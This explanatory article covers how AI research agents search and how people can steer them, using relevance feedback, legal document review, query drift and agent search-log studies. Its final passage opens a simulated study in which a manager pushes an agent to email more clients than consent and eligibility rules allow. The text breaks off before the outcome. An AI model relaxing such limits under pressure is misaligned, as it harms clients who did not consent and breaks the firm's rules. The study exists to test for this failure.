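# Steering AI research agents with feedback on their searches

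## How a research agent searches and where a person can step in

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, plans how to answer it, searches, reads and writes a report, over many steps that its user doesn't individually dictate. AI companies mostly sell these agents as "deep research". The user may simply wait for the report or may intervene along the way. Steering means any human input after the first request that changes what the agent searches for or how it uses what it finds. Some steering takes real work, such as rewriting a plan line by line. Lightweight feedback, such as labeling a source, choosing between two directions or writing a one-sentence correction, takes seconds to a minute. The practical question is whether lightweight feedback can keep an agent focused on what its user wants to know.

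By late 2026, the main chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, all have research agents. Gemini offers its agent to signed-in adults within a daily limit, while Claude reserves its agent for paying customers, according to TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026). In September, OpenAI added its agent to ChatGPT Work and Codex, where it can produce an editable document, a presentation, a spreadsheet or a website, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. Google's developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, estimates that a typical task takes about 80 searches and costs $1 to $3. The more thorough "Max" version may run up to 160 searches, for $3 to $7. Most tasks finish within 20 minutes, and the maximum is 60. Google recommends the agent for literature reviews, market analysis and due diligence.

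### One run, step by step

Suppose a parent asks a research agent, "Does evening phone use delay sleep in teenagers?" The stages in this example follow *Open Deep Research* (2025), which describes an open-source agent from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building such systems. *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well research agents use feedback, adopted the same design and named its roles: planner, supervisor, researchers and reporter. A language model fills each role.

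The planner works first. It may ask the user clarifying questions about scope, purpose or emphasis. It then condenses the exchange into a brief containing the question, its limits and its purpose. For the parent's question, the brief might specify ages 13 to 18, phone use in the two hours before bed, and when the teenager falls asleep.

The supervisor splits the brief into sub-questions and gives each to a separate researcher. One might look for surveys of phone habits and bedtimes, another for experiments that remove phones from bedrooms, and a third for research on the effects of screen light. The researchers work in parallel, and each holds only its own sub-question and the material it has read. LangChain's developers separated the work this way after trying a single agent on requests with several topics. That agent had to hold the text for every topic at once, and it ran fewer searches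 on each topic before stopping.

Each researcher then works in a loop. It writes a search engine query, such as "randomized trial smartphone restriction adolescents sleep onset". The search engine returns a list of pages, ranked by how well each seems to match the query. The researcher reads some of them and uses what it found to write its next query. A page far down the list will probably never reach the report, so the wording of a query matters a good deal. The search engine receives only that wording, so the parent's reasons for asking affect the results only if they have affected the query. Over many rounds, the queries can move away from the original question, which is called query drift.

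When the loop ends, the researcher summarizes its findings with their sources, leaving out failed searches and irrelevant pages. The supervisor compares these summaries with the brief and sends out more researchers to fill any gaps. Once the summaries seem to cover the brief, the reporter uses both to write the whole report in one pass.

Other systems share this structure. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's description of Claude's Research feature, in which one agent plans and then creates others that search at the same time. A diagram of the system in The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* also shows a sub-agent for citations.

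The supervisor checks the work against the brief, which is its only access to what the parent wanted. If the planner has mistakenly written a brief about screen light, the parent will get the wrong report even if the researchers search well and the supervisor finds no gaps. The summaries may not reveal the mistake either, since a researcher on the wrong track also produces a tidy summary. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that early misunderstandings of scope, emphasis, audience or time horizon can grow as the work moves through planning, search and writing.

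### What a first request leaves out

Several words in the parent's question are vague. "Delay sleep" could mean a later bedtime, a longer wait for sleep after lights out, or a shift in the body clock. "Phone use" could mean the light of the screen, the excitement of messaging, or the hours spent on the phone. The parent also doesn't say what the answer is for. A parent deciding whether to collect phones at nine o'clock needs to know if removing them helps. A doctoral student preparing a trial could type the same question but want a different report, one that critiques how earlier studies measured sleep.

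People leave these things out because spelling them out takes effort and some seem too obvious to type. They also can't include what they don't know yet. A parent who has never thought about the difference between a survey and an experiment, for example, cannot ask the agent to favor one. *InterDeepResearch* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people work alongside these agents, argues that a first query cannot fully capture what a user wants because intentions change as findings come in.

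LangChain repeats OpenAI's remark that users rarely give enough context, but offers no count. IDRBench uses 100 research tasks, in 22 fields, from an existing test. The researchers found many of the original requests too detailed to leave much room for clarification. The longest ran to about 800 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, which is several hundred words. To make room for questions, the researchers had a language model shorten each request by between 10 and 90 percent. Users can evidently say nearly everything at the start if they write about a page.

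### Three ways a report can fail

A report on the parent's question could be false, for example because it cites a trial that does not exist or reverses a finding. It could be accurate but badly written, with the answer on page nine. It could also be accurate and readable but answer a different question, such as by carefully reviewing how screen light affects hormones when the parent wanted to know whether to collect the phones.

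Steering mainly helps with reports that answer the wrong question. Nobody can detect that problem from the report alone, because only the user knows what they wanted to find out. In contrast, a fact-checker with access to the sources can catch a false claim without the user's help, and developers can often fix bad writing by changing the system. For example, LangChain's early agents wrote sections of a report in parallel, and the sections did not fit together. The developers fixed this by having one model write the whole report at the end.

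The boundary is not exact. The parent wants to know whether something is really true, and for such requests LangChain's developers consider the quality of sources much more important than the breadth of the search. A user who tells the agent to prefer experiments to surveys therefore changes both what the report covers and how far anyone should believe it.

Report alignment is how fully a report covers what a particular user wanted covered, regardless of its accuracy or style. Feng and colleagues measure it by comparing the agent's report with a target report that reflects one particular set of choices about coverage and emphasis. In one of their measures, a language model lists 8 to 20 aspects that the unshortened request calls for, then grades both reports on each aspect from 0 to 5. The score for each aspect is the agent's grade divided by the target's, capped at 1, and the report's score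 is the average across all aspects. If the target earns a 4 on "experiments that remove phones" and the agent's report earns a 2, the aspect scores 0.5.

The score does not measure whether a report is true, which the researchers leave to other tests. A report with a low score may still be good, because the target is only one of several reasonable answers and a different user might have preferred what the agent wrote.

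### Four points at which a person can act

A person can step in before the run, when the agent pauses for input, by interrupting while it works, and after it delivers the report. The product's developer decides which of these it allows. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes this argument by imagining an agent that gets the same research request under five designs, each with a different role for the user. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over any part of it. A consultant comments on the plan, answers questions along the way and can ask for changes, but only by sending messages. An approver can see the plan, but the agent asks only for things like passwords and sign-offs. An observer has an activity log and an off-switch. Most commercial research agents today give the user a role close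 to the consultant's.

Before the run, the user sees an empty request box and then, in many products, a clarifying question or a proposed plan. ChatGPT drafts a plan that the user can edit, and it can limit the search to websites that the user names, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Google's agent can return a plan and revise it as many times as the user asks, in plain language. That option is off by default in the version for developers, so people who use an application built on the agent may never see a plan. Stepping in at this stage takes about a minute of reading and typing, and it wastes no research because the agent hasn't started. The parent could strike out the section on screen light and ask for experiments instead. However, the user has to judge the plan before seeing any evidence.

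At a pause, the agent stops to ask the user a question, ideally one raised by its findings so far, and waits for a reply. In the parent's case, it might ask whether to concentrate on school nights or cover weekends as well. In IDRBench, Feng and colleagues let agents pause once during planning, up to three times during the research and once before writing, asking one or two questions each time. On the English tasks, the agents' messages averaged between 140 and 262 tokens, depending on the model. The replies averaged between 103 and 127 tokens, which is fewer than a hundred words. A language model simulated the user, so these figures show how much text a pause involves but not how annoying real users would find it. If a real user is away when the agent asks, the agent either waits or carries on with a guess.

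To step in during a run without being prompted by the agent, a user has to be watching it, and few users do. ChatGPT shows its progress live and lets the user interrupt at any time to change the focus or the sources. Typing the message may take ten seconds, but knowing when to send it requires attention over a run of perhaps 20 minutes, and the display has to show enough to justify that attention. Pan and colleagues asked eight frequent users to think aloud while their preferred agents worked. One, who used OpenAI's agent, could see that it was searching or reading but not what it was searching for. Another had seen research leave the intended direction and could only "watch helplessly". All eight wanted some way to redirect the agent as it worked, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had asked each of them to choose a task in which they would want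 to take an active part. The complaint about missing controls is also somewhat out of date, since ChatGPT now accepts interruptions.

Interrupting a search also creates technical work. In a design like LangChain's, each researcher is given only its own sub-question, so if the parent writes "forget screen light, look at bedtimes", the supervisor has to stop one researcher, brief another, and decide what to do with the pages already read.

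Once the report is finished, the user can see the full text, its sources and, in ChatGPT, a history of the research. Some changes take little more effort than an ordinary chat message. Google, for example, lets users ask for an explanation or a fuller version of a section without restarting the task. Adding research that the agent never did takes longer. Participants in the study by Pan and colleagues complained that a correction at this stage set off another lengthy cycle, and that the earlier research was hard to get at when they wanted to build on it. By Google's estimates, a second typical run costs another $1 to $3 and takes up to about 20 minutes, and the user then has a second long report to read. But waiting gives the user a better basis for the correction. The parent may not realize that school nights were the real concern until the report arrives and treats every night alike.

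## Marking results as relevant or not

The easiest correction a person can make is to mark a search result as relevant or not relevant. Researchers have studied how computers can use these marks since the 1960s. Their main method is relevance feedback, in which the system uses the person's judgments to rewrite the query and then searches again. J. J. Rocchio developed it in a 1966 doctoral thesis at Harvard, but people usually cite the account in a 1971 book on SMART, an experimental search system.

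The method is meant for people who can't write a good query because they don't know what the collection contains. Salton and Buckley (1990), in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, recommend treating the first search as a trial run that only has to turn up a few useful items. The user marks those items, and the system uses them to choose which words to add to the query.

### From labels to a new query

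SMART stored each document as a vector, which is a list of numbers with one entry per term. A term got a high number, or weight, if it appeared often in that document and in few others. Queries were vectors too. To score a document, the system multiplied each query weight by the document's weight for the same term and added up the products. It ranked the documents with the highest totals first.

Rocchio worked out which query would be best if the system already knew every relevant document. It is the average of the relevant documents minus the average of all the others. A system that knew this would have no need to search, so the practical formula uses the few documents that the user has labeled. It also keeps the old query, so that a handful of labels can't replace the question:

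new query = α × old query + β × mean of relevant documents − γ × mean of non-relevant documents

The numbers α, β and γ set how much each part counts. Suppose that an agent working on the parent's question has searched for "screen sleep". The parent marks some pages about teenagers' bedtimes as relevant and some laboratory studies of hormones as not relevant. With α = 1, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.15, and only four terms to keep track of, the calculation is:

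| | screen | sleep | teenager | melatonin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old query | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of relevant pages | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Mean of non-relevant pages | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| New query | 1.27 | 1.51 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

For "screen", the sum is 1 + 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.15 × 0.2 = 1.27. "Teenager" enters the query at 0.60 because the relevant pages use it heavily and the non-relevant pages don't use it at all. "Melatonin" would have entered at 0.15, since the relevant pages mention it a little, but the non-relevant pages cancel it out.

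The new weights change the order of pages that the parent hasn't seen. Suppose one unread page, about teenagers' bedtimes, has weights of 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0 for the four terms, and another, about screen light and hormones, has weights of 0.5, 0.6, 0 and 0.9. The old query gives the hormone page the higher score, 1.1 to 1.0, but the new query gives the bedtime page the higher score, 2.00 to 1.54.

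Stephen Robertson and Karen Spärck Jones published a version based on probability in 1976. For each term, they estimated p, the chance that a relevant document contains it, and u, the chance that a non-relevant document does. The term's weight is log[p(1 − u) / u(1 − p)], which is large when the term is common in relevant documents and rare elsewhere. Suppose a user labels four pages as relevant in a collection of 1,000, and three of the four contain both "teenager" and "screen". If 50 of the 1,000 pages contain "teenager" and 500 contain "screen", the weights are about 3.8 and 0.9. The rarer word counts for much more, even though both words appear in the same three labelled pages. In Salton and Buckley's tests, this approach generally did somewhat worse than adding and subtracting vectors. They suggest that it loses useful information, such as the weights in the original query.

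### What a few labels gain

These tests often measure precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search has retrieved. Both can overstate how much relevance feedback helps, because a query built from a page the user liked will put that page at the top, though the user has already read it. Salton and Buckley therefore removed every document the user would already have seen and compared the old and new queries on the rest.

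They tried one round of feedback on six collections, the largest with 12,684 documents, and assumed that the user had judged the first 15 results. The best method, Eleanor Ide's variant of Rocchio's, adds every relevant document at full weight and subtracts only the highest-ranked non-relevant one. It raised precision (averaged over three levels of recall) by 47 percent in the collection that gained least and by 160 percent in the one that gained most.

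Short queries tended to gain more from labels. Queries averaged 9 terms in the collection with the largest gain and 28 in the one with the smallest. Six collections are too few to confirm this pattern, but it makes sense because a short query omits more information that labels can supply. A user who has written a detailed brief will probably gain less from labels than one who typed a single line.

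Fifteen labels is still a lot to ask of someone waiting for a report. Buckley and Robertson (2008) organized a test that included smaller numbers of labels at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and describe it in *Relevance Feedback Track Overview*. Fifteen research groups received identical labels for 264 queries, most of them eight words or shorter. Each group ran its system with no labels, with one relevant document, with three relevant and three non-relevant documents, with ten labeled documents, and with 40 to 800 labeled documents. The organizers removed all the labeled documents before scoring the results.

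Labels helped overall, but the amount varied widely between systems. One system went from an average of 1.5 relevant documents in its first ten results to 4.4. Another, which had the best first ten results before labeling, didn't improve them but found more relevant documents further down. No more than a third of the systems improved steadily as the number of labels grew. Even with 40 or more labels per query, many systems did worse than the best systems did with none, so their users would have gained more by switching to a better search engine than by labeling results.

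Most groups that studied non-relevant documents also found them of little help, which fits the small value of γ in the worked example. A page can be irrelevant for many reasons, so knowing that one page is irrelevant does little to help find the relevant ones.

The way the organizers chose documents made small sets of labels more useful than they might be in practice. They picked documents that earlier systems had ranked highly and made sure that the set of six included three relevant ones. A real user looking at the first six results of a bad search may find nothing to mark as relevant.

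The organizers also had two assessors judge some of the same documents. Of the 200 documents that at least one assessor called relevant, both called only 85 (42 percent) relevant. This disagreement is a problem for people running a competition, and it is also a reason for a research agent to ask its user what is relevant instead of relying on someone else's judgment.

Newer search engines often match meanings instead of words. A neural network turns each query and document into an embedding, a list of numbers that no longer correspond to particular terms, and the engine retrieves documents whose embeddings are close to the query's. Rocchio's formula still works on embeddings. *Embedding Surgery* (Amendola, Mallia and Perego, 2026) changes the documents' embeddings instead of the query's. If a label implies that page A should outrank page B, it finds the smallest change to the two pages' embeddings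 that puts A ahead.

With human judgments of the first 20 results, this raised the score of the first ten by 20 to 61 percent across four embedding models and four sets of queries. The score, nDCG@10, is higher when the documents are more relevant and when the most relevant ones are nearer the top. But the gains come largely from reordering documents that people had already judged, an effect that Salton and Buckley took care to remove. Amendola and colleagues present the figures as a test under ideal conditions.

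They also checked whether labels for one query help with the next, which matters more for an agent that writes dozens of queries. In 20 recorded conversations, they applied the labels for the opening question and found almost no effect on the questions that followed. They then tested 169 pairs of queries that shared a relevant page. With one of the embedding models, labels for the first query improved results for the second in 54 pairs and worsened them slightly in one. In most of the remaining pairs, a relevant page already ranked first for the second query. The labels evidently helped a later search when it needed the same page, and otherwise did very little. If the parent labels a page during one search, the agent needs some other way to apply that judgment to its next 20 searches.

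### Document review in law and medicine

Relevance feedback has worked best in practice where people need to find nearly every relevant document. In a lawsuit, one side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails for those that match the other side's request. Medical researchers writing a systematic review need nearly every study on a treatment, because any they miss could change the conclusion.

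People are bad at judging how many of the relevant documents they have found. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, lawyers and paralegals wrote queries for 51 requests and kept searching until they believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents, but on average they had found about 20 percent.

Continuous active learning does this work with relevance feedback. Cormack and Grossman (2014), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, start with a keyword search and have a reviewer label 1,000 of the results. A classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, then scores every document in the collection. The reviewer labels the 1,000 highest-scoring unread documents, the classifier learns again from all the labels so far, and the cycle repeats until the reviewer decides to stop.

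A year later, in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) cut the starting material to a single relevant document. The classifier also needs examples of what to reject, so the system picks 100 documents at random and temporarily treats them as non-relevant. This is nearly always correct because relevant documents are rare. The reviewer labels the highest-scoring document, and the system retrains with a new random 100. The next two batches have two and three documents, and later batches grow by about a tenth each time. Small batches at the start let the system learn from the early labels before it chooses more documents.

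The table shows how many documents a reviewer had to read to reach 75 percent recall on four requests in a collection of 723,537 documents from the energy company Enron. The comparison method trains its classifier only on randomly picked documents, and the researchers used the training size that turned out, in hindsight, to work best.

| Request | Relevant documents | Read with random training | Read with continuous active learning (2014) | Read when starting from a written description (2015) |
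|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 2,454 | 56,000 | 6,000 | 2,200 |
| Transactions under one accounting standard | 9,514 | 26,000 | 11,000 | 8,300 |
| Financial forecasts | 1,826 | 99,000 | 6,000 | 4,100 |
| Fantasy football | 8,850 | 35,000 | 11,000 | 8,000 |

On the first request, 75 percent recall means about 1,840 relevant documents, so roughly five of every six documents the reviewer read in the 2015 version were relevant. Part of the improvement over 2014 came from a better way of representing the text. With that change, the older procedure needed 3,400 documents. Results were similar in the 2014 study for four other matters from real legal proceedings, where reaching 75 percent recall took 4,000 to 18,000 documents, compared with 7,000 to 85,000 for random training.

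Both studies simulated the reviewer by replaying labels that people had recorded earlier, including the wrong ones. In one of the real legal matters, only 31 percent of the documents that the simulated reviewer called relevant were truly relevant, and the method still worked. Real reviewers are also inconsistent, which a replay can't show. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2024) compares two later live reviews in which human assessors used continuous active learning on the same documents for a large Irish lawsuit.

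The method struggles when few documents are relevant. When the researchers started the financial forecasts search from 1,000 random documents instead of a keyword search, only two of them were relevant, and the reviewer would have had to read 637,000 documents to reach 75 percent recall. The 2015 version avoids that problem by starting from a relevant document, but it still failed on a few topics with very few other relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman point out that such failures are easy to notice, because the search returns almost nothing relevant, and that the reviewer can start again from a different example.

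Knowing when to stop is much harder. In the 2014 tests, recall climbed quickly to about 70 percent and then flattened, so the last relevant documents took far more reading to find than the first. How much reading is enough is partly a legal question, since American court rules limit a search whose burden outweighs its likely benefit. According to Cormack and Grossman, a reviewer who has found many relevant documents and then finds few more has probably found the vast majority, but they had no reliable and efficient way to measure the share found.

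A reviewer can estimate how many relevant documents are still missing by labeling a random sample of the unread ones, but a precise estimate takes many labels. Suppose a reviewer has found 800 relevant documents and 100,000 remain unread. The reviewer labels 1,000 of these at random and finds two relevant. The best estimate is that 200 are still missing, for a recall of 80 percent. But with a count of only two, the true number missing could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 720, which puts recall between 53 and 97 percent. Narrowing that range would take thousands more labels, nearly all of them on irrelevant documents.

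Researchers are still working on better rules for when to stop searching. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam, 2025) trains a model by trial and error to make this decision. The same trained model can be used for different recall targets, and it compared well with several existing methods on medical, legal and news collections. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) addresses the same problem. Research agents also have to decide when to stop, usually with less information. The supervisor in LangChain's design stops when the summaries seem to cover the brief, which is similar to how Blair and Maron's lawyers decided they were done.

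### Three labels instead of thousands

Even at half a minute per document, the 2,200 labels for the prepay request would take more than 18 hours. Lawyers accept this in a document review because somebody has to read the relevant documents anyway, so they would have done most of the work regardless, but the user of a research agent is trying to avoid that reading.

The success of document review is therefore weak evidence about a user who gives three labels. In the 2015 version, three labels cover only the first two batches, and the published results describe performance after hundreds or thousands. The goal also differs, because the parent needs a handful of good studies and will never know or care whether the agent found 75 percent of all the good ones.

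The 2014 study compared asking reviewers about the documents most likely to be relevant with asking about those the classifier was least sure of. The first approach generally found more relevant documents for the same effort, and it showed reviewers important documents early. It seems worth borrowing. An agent that wants three labels could ask about its three best sources, which the user may want to look at anyway.

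The TREC experiment is the better guide to how a few labels affect the next search. It found that they usually help, by an amount that depends on the system. A language model can also supply labels that a user has no patience to give. Jedidi (2026) tested this in *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs*, using 13 collections on subjects from COVID-19 to personal finance. BM25, a standard word-matching method, ran the first search. A language model then graded the top ten results from 0 to 3, and Rocchio's formula built a new query from those that shared the highest grade, without subtracting anything for the rest.

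The average score, on a scale of 100, rose from 36.5 with no feedback to 43.0. When the system assumed that the top eight results were relevant (pseudo-relevance feedback), the score was 37.3, so most of the gain came from checking the results before using them. The scores cover the whole list of results, so some of the improvement may come from labeled pages moving up the list. Embedding-based search gained less from the same feedback. When Jedidi gave identical labeled documents to BM25 and to an embedding-based search engine, BM25 scored 46.1 and the other 42.5, even though BM25 had scored lower without feedback.

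The study also compared grading with an alternative that was harder to beat, in which the language model ignored the search results and wrote eight imaginary passages that answered the query. The formula then took its terms from those passages. This scored 44.5, slightly more than grading ten real results. Grading matched that score at about 20 results and exceeded it after about 40.

A person's three labels therefore have a fairly narrow use. A language model can already judge whether each of 40 pages matches the words of a query. The person's labels are most valuable when they reflect something the query doesn't say, for example when the parent rejects a well-matched page because it reports a survey and the parent wants experiments. Tests like Jedidi's can't measure this benefit, because they count a page as relevant if it matches the query as written. They may therefore undervalue human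 labels for questions where the user has left a lot unsaid.

### What a sentence can add

A label shows which result was good but not why. Suppose the parent marks a Norwegian survey of 15-year-olds' bedtimes as relevant. The parent may have liked the age group, the focus on bedtimes, the recent date or the plain writing. Rocchio's formula doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so it adds weight to every prominent term on the page, including "Norway". More labels help because the formula averages over the relevant pages, which favors terms that appear in all of them over incidental ones. With only three labels, incidental terms can still carry considerable weight.

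A sentence of feedback can tell the agent why a result is or isn't relevant. "I want studies where somebody took the phones away" applies even to pages the agent hasn't found yet. A sentence can also reject a topic more precisely than a label can. "Leave out screen light" excludes one topic, whereas a "not relevant" mark on a page about screen light and bedtimes could count against both topics.

Cormack and Grossman's 2015 document review study allows a rough comparison of the two. They started some searches from a relevant document and others from a short description of the topic, such as "engagement in structured commodity transactions known as prepay transactions". For that topic, searches reached 75 percent recall after 2,200 documents when they started from the description, and after 2,400 when they started from relevant documents. Across all their tests, any difference between the starting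 points was smaller than the variation due to chance. A short description helped about as much as a relevant document, even though the classifier could only count the words in it. A language model can interpret a description, so it should be able to get more out of it, though this experiment can't show how much more.

Some recent systems turn relevance labels into written guidance for the search. In *Seek* (2026), a language model grades new results in each round, and the grades guide the passages it writes for the next search. *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2026) takes a simpler approach and lets only approved results expand the query. *ADORE* (2026) goes furthest, converting the grades into feedback on what to reinforce, what to suppress and what the search has not yet covered well. This worked better than returning the retrieved pages to the model without comment. A model also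 made those judgments, by checking pages against the original query. None of these methods gives the system information about what the parent wanted but didn't type.

Research agents will often need a similar translation. An ordinary web search engine accepts words, so an agent that uses one can't send it Rocchio's weights. Unless the user explains the label, the agent has to guess the reason for it and then write a different query. In a design with separate researchers, the reason also has to reach all of them, or the label will affect only the search in which the user gave it.

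The advantage of labels is that people can give them without knowing their own reasons. A parent who doesn't know to ask for experiments can still notice which pages are convincing. After three labels, an agent could state its guess ("You seem to prefer studies that changed what teenagers did") and let the parent accept or correct it.

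## Noticing when the searches have drifted

Pseudo-relevance feedback treats the top results as relevant when nobody has labeled them, and takes new query words from them. This improves the average search, but when the top results have little to do with the question, the next search finds more pages like them.

In 1998, Mandar Mitra, Amit Singhal and Chris Buckley described this problem as "query drift", a change in a search's focus caused by adding the wrong words to the query. They had a single automatic rewrite in mind, whereas a research agent may rewrite its queries dozens of times.

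### How a query drifts

Suppose the agent searches for "screen sleep" again, but this time the parent isn't there to label the results. Three of the top four pages are laboratory studies of melatonin and one is about teenagers' bedtimes. The system assumes that all four are relevant and has nothing to subtract. With the same page weights as before, the calculation gives:

| | screen | sleep | teenager | melatonin |
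|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old query | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the top four pages | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| New query without the parent | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| New query with the parent's labels | 1.27 | 1.51 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

"Melatonin" now has four times the weight of "teenager". In the earlier example, the unread page about hormones now scores 2.03 and the one about bedtimes scores 1.56, a wider lead than under the old query.

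The next round makes the drift worse. If the new query returns four melatonin pages and the system repeats the calculation, "melatonin" rises to 1.35, just above "screen", a word from the original query, at 1.34. Each step looks reasonable by itself because the system only takes words from pages that match its current query well.

### Protecting the original query

One remedy is to start every rewrite from the original query instead of the latest one. In the second round above, that would leave "melatonin" at 0.75 and "screen" at 1.15. RM3, a standard method of pseudo-relevance feedback, does this by reserving a fixed share of the new query for the original words. *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* gives the formula:

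new weight of a term = λ × its share of the original query + (1 − λ) × its share of the top results

In the parent's case, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts "melatonin" from 21 percent of the new query to 8 percent, and "teenager" from 5 percent to 2. These figures leave out the extra weight RM3 gives to pages that match the query best. A high λ limits the damage from bad words and the benefit of good ones by the same proportion.

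Another remedy is to run both the original and the expanded query and merge the two lists of results. A page that ranks high only because of the added words then has to compete with pages that rank high on both lists. *Query-drift prevention for robust query expansion* (2008) reports that merging gave significantly better results than the original query alone, and more consistent results than the expanded query alone.

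A system can also expand the query only when it expects an improvement. Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft, in *A Language Modeling Framework for Selective Query Expansion*, point out that expansion typically helps and hurts nearly equal numbers of queries, though the gains are slightly larger on average. Their method runs the original and expanded queries, then picks out the words that are unusually common in the original results. If those words are much less common in the expanded results, the system shows the original results instead.

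In a test with 50 queries, the three that this method flagged most strongly were about Lyme disease, supercritical fluids and Greek stoicism, and expansion had harmed all three. The method missed "Legionnaires' disease", for which expansion had brought in documents about soldiers and veterans. Those documents also mentioned disease, so their vocabulary seemed to fit the query. Across seven sets of queries, the method raised average precision on four and lowered it slightly on three.

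All these remedies treat the original query as a good guide to what the user wants. That doesn't help the parent much, because "screen sleep" brought up the melatonin pages. A fuller description of the question can help more. In *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, a language model removes irrelevant pages before RM3 takes any words from them. On one standard collection, this raised average precision from 20.0 to 21.4 out of 100. When the model also received a paragraph explaining what should count as relevant, the score reached 23.9. A perfect filter would have scored 27.5. The paragraph also greatly reduced the number of queries that expansion made worse.

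### What agents' search logs record

A research agent can go wrong on its first query. In an example from *Fishing for Answers* (2025), a user who had left a company three years earlier asked whether they could still recover their housing fund contributions. The agent searched for "Regulations on housing provident fund withdrawal time limits after resignation". The search returned the ordinary rules for withdrawals instead of the law on recovering contributions from a former employer, even though the query looks like a more professional version of the question.

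*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents generally change their queries. It analyzed 14.44 million searches that outside agents sent in the second half of 2025 to DeepResearchGym, a service that searches a fixed copy of the web. The researchers grouped the searches into 3.97 million sessions by how closely related the queries were and how soon one followed another. They then used a language model to classify about 339,000 steps from one query to the next. A second model gave the same classification for 95 percent of a sample.

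| Change from one query to the next | Share of steps | New words that earlier results contained | Overlap between old and new results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the query | 22% | 78% | 23% |
| Broadening it | 9% | 53% | 23% |
| Moving to another aspect of the topic | 37% | 70% | 7% |
| Repeating it almost exactly | 32% | 21% | 78% |

Agents broaden a query only 9 percent of the time, and when they do, they narrow the next one nearly half the time. In one session, an agent searched for Napoleon's campaigns in general, narrowed to Italy in 1796, dropped the extra detail, and then narrowed again to the Egyptian expedition. Agents may broaden too rarely, since broadening is how they recover from a search that has become too specific. We can't tell from the logs, because they don't record when an agent needed to broaden its search.

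Repetition is a different problem from drift, since the agent keeps making similar searches. In sessions that looked for facts, near repeats grew to 43 percent of steps by the ninth step. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in seven agents, which found fewer new documents as they went on and kept returning to old ones. In one run, the agent had enough information to answer after 8 steps but continued to step 23.

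In the log study, an average of 54 percent of new query words had already appeared in results from earlier in the session. This suggests that off-topic results can supply the words for an agent's next search, a problem also found in pseudo-relevance feedback. The overlap isn't proof, because an agent could have chosen a word without noticing it in the results. The researchers also counted only exact matches, so they missed cases where an agent paraphrased what it had read.

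Some of the remaining words come from the agent's own assumptions. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave three research agents detailed questions and vaguer versions of them. With the vaguer versions, the agents filled the gaps from what they had learned in training, so their queries drew less on the user's words and more on words that had not appeared in the question, earlier queries or search results. Their answers met the original need less well, but the sources they cited supported their claims about as often as before, so a user who checked only the citations would not have noticed the problem.

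### How far the queries move

Ning and colleagues also measured the distance between the first and last queries of each session, defined as 1 minus the similarity of their embeddings, so identical queries have a distance of 0. The average was 0.21 for fact-finding sessions, 0.22 for how-to sessions and 0.28 for sessions that involved comparison or analysis. Queries picked at random from the logs had an average similarity of 0.12, or a distance of 0.88. The last query of a typical session was therefore fairly similar to the first.

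This measure can miss drift. The first query in the log is often already the agent's rewording of what its user asked. In the housing fund example, the agent could have stayed very close to its first query and still answered the wrong question. The measure also compares only the start and end of the session. A single move to another aspect of the topic covers an average distance of 0.45, so an agent could go far off course, collect misleading pages and return without affecting the figure.

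The logs don't record the user's question, the agent's instructions or whether the final answer was good. They can show that an agent repeated a query six times, but not whether it was stuck or carefully checking a result. The service is also aimed at researchers, and 89 percent of the sessions the model classified were searches for facts. People who ask commercial research agents for long reports may see a different mix of sessions.

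Wen and colleagues used the same measure of distance in their experiment, where they did know the full question. The distance rose significantly for all three agents only when the researchers removed every kind of detail they could, including limits on scope, technical terms and preferences about the answer. Yet leaving out just one important detail could significantly reduce how well the answers met the user's need, so distance from the first query is evidently a rather insensitive warning sign.

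Agents also search too quickly for a person to supervise each step. In the logs, 89 percent of queries came less than a minute after the previous one, and 56 percent came within ten seconds. Waiting for a person to approve each query would hold up the agent. It is more practical to monitor the queries with software, or to have a person review them during a pause or after the run.

Soudani and colleagues built software of this kind. After each search, it estimates how many of the question's requirements the agent has covered, what share of the results are new, and how much the query differs from the previous one. To catch drift, it also estimates how close the query is to the user's question. The software then lets the agent continue, tells it to change course, or stops the search. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions with a fixed collection of documents, it saved 14 searches and raised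 accuracy by 3 percent on average. The agents in that test had the full question to compare with, including all its requirements, while an agent working from "screen sleep" would have much less.

### Drifting queries and bad outcomes

A query that ignores one of the user's limits doesn't always lead to a bad result. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, measured such queries and bad results separately by simulating a small asset management firm in Hong Kong. The agent had to email quarterly updates to existing clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. Only 14 people in the firm's 415-record database met all three conditions. A simulated manager then complained, three times in some runs and six in others, that the agent was reaching too few people, but never gave permission to relax a condition.

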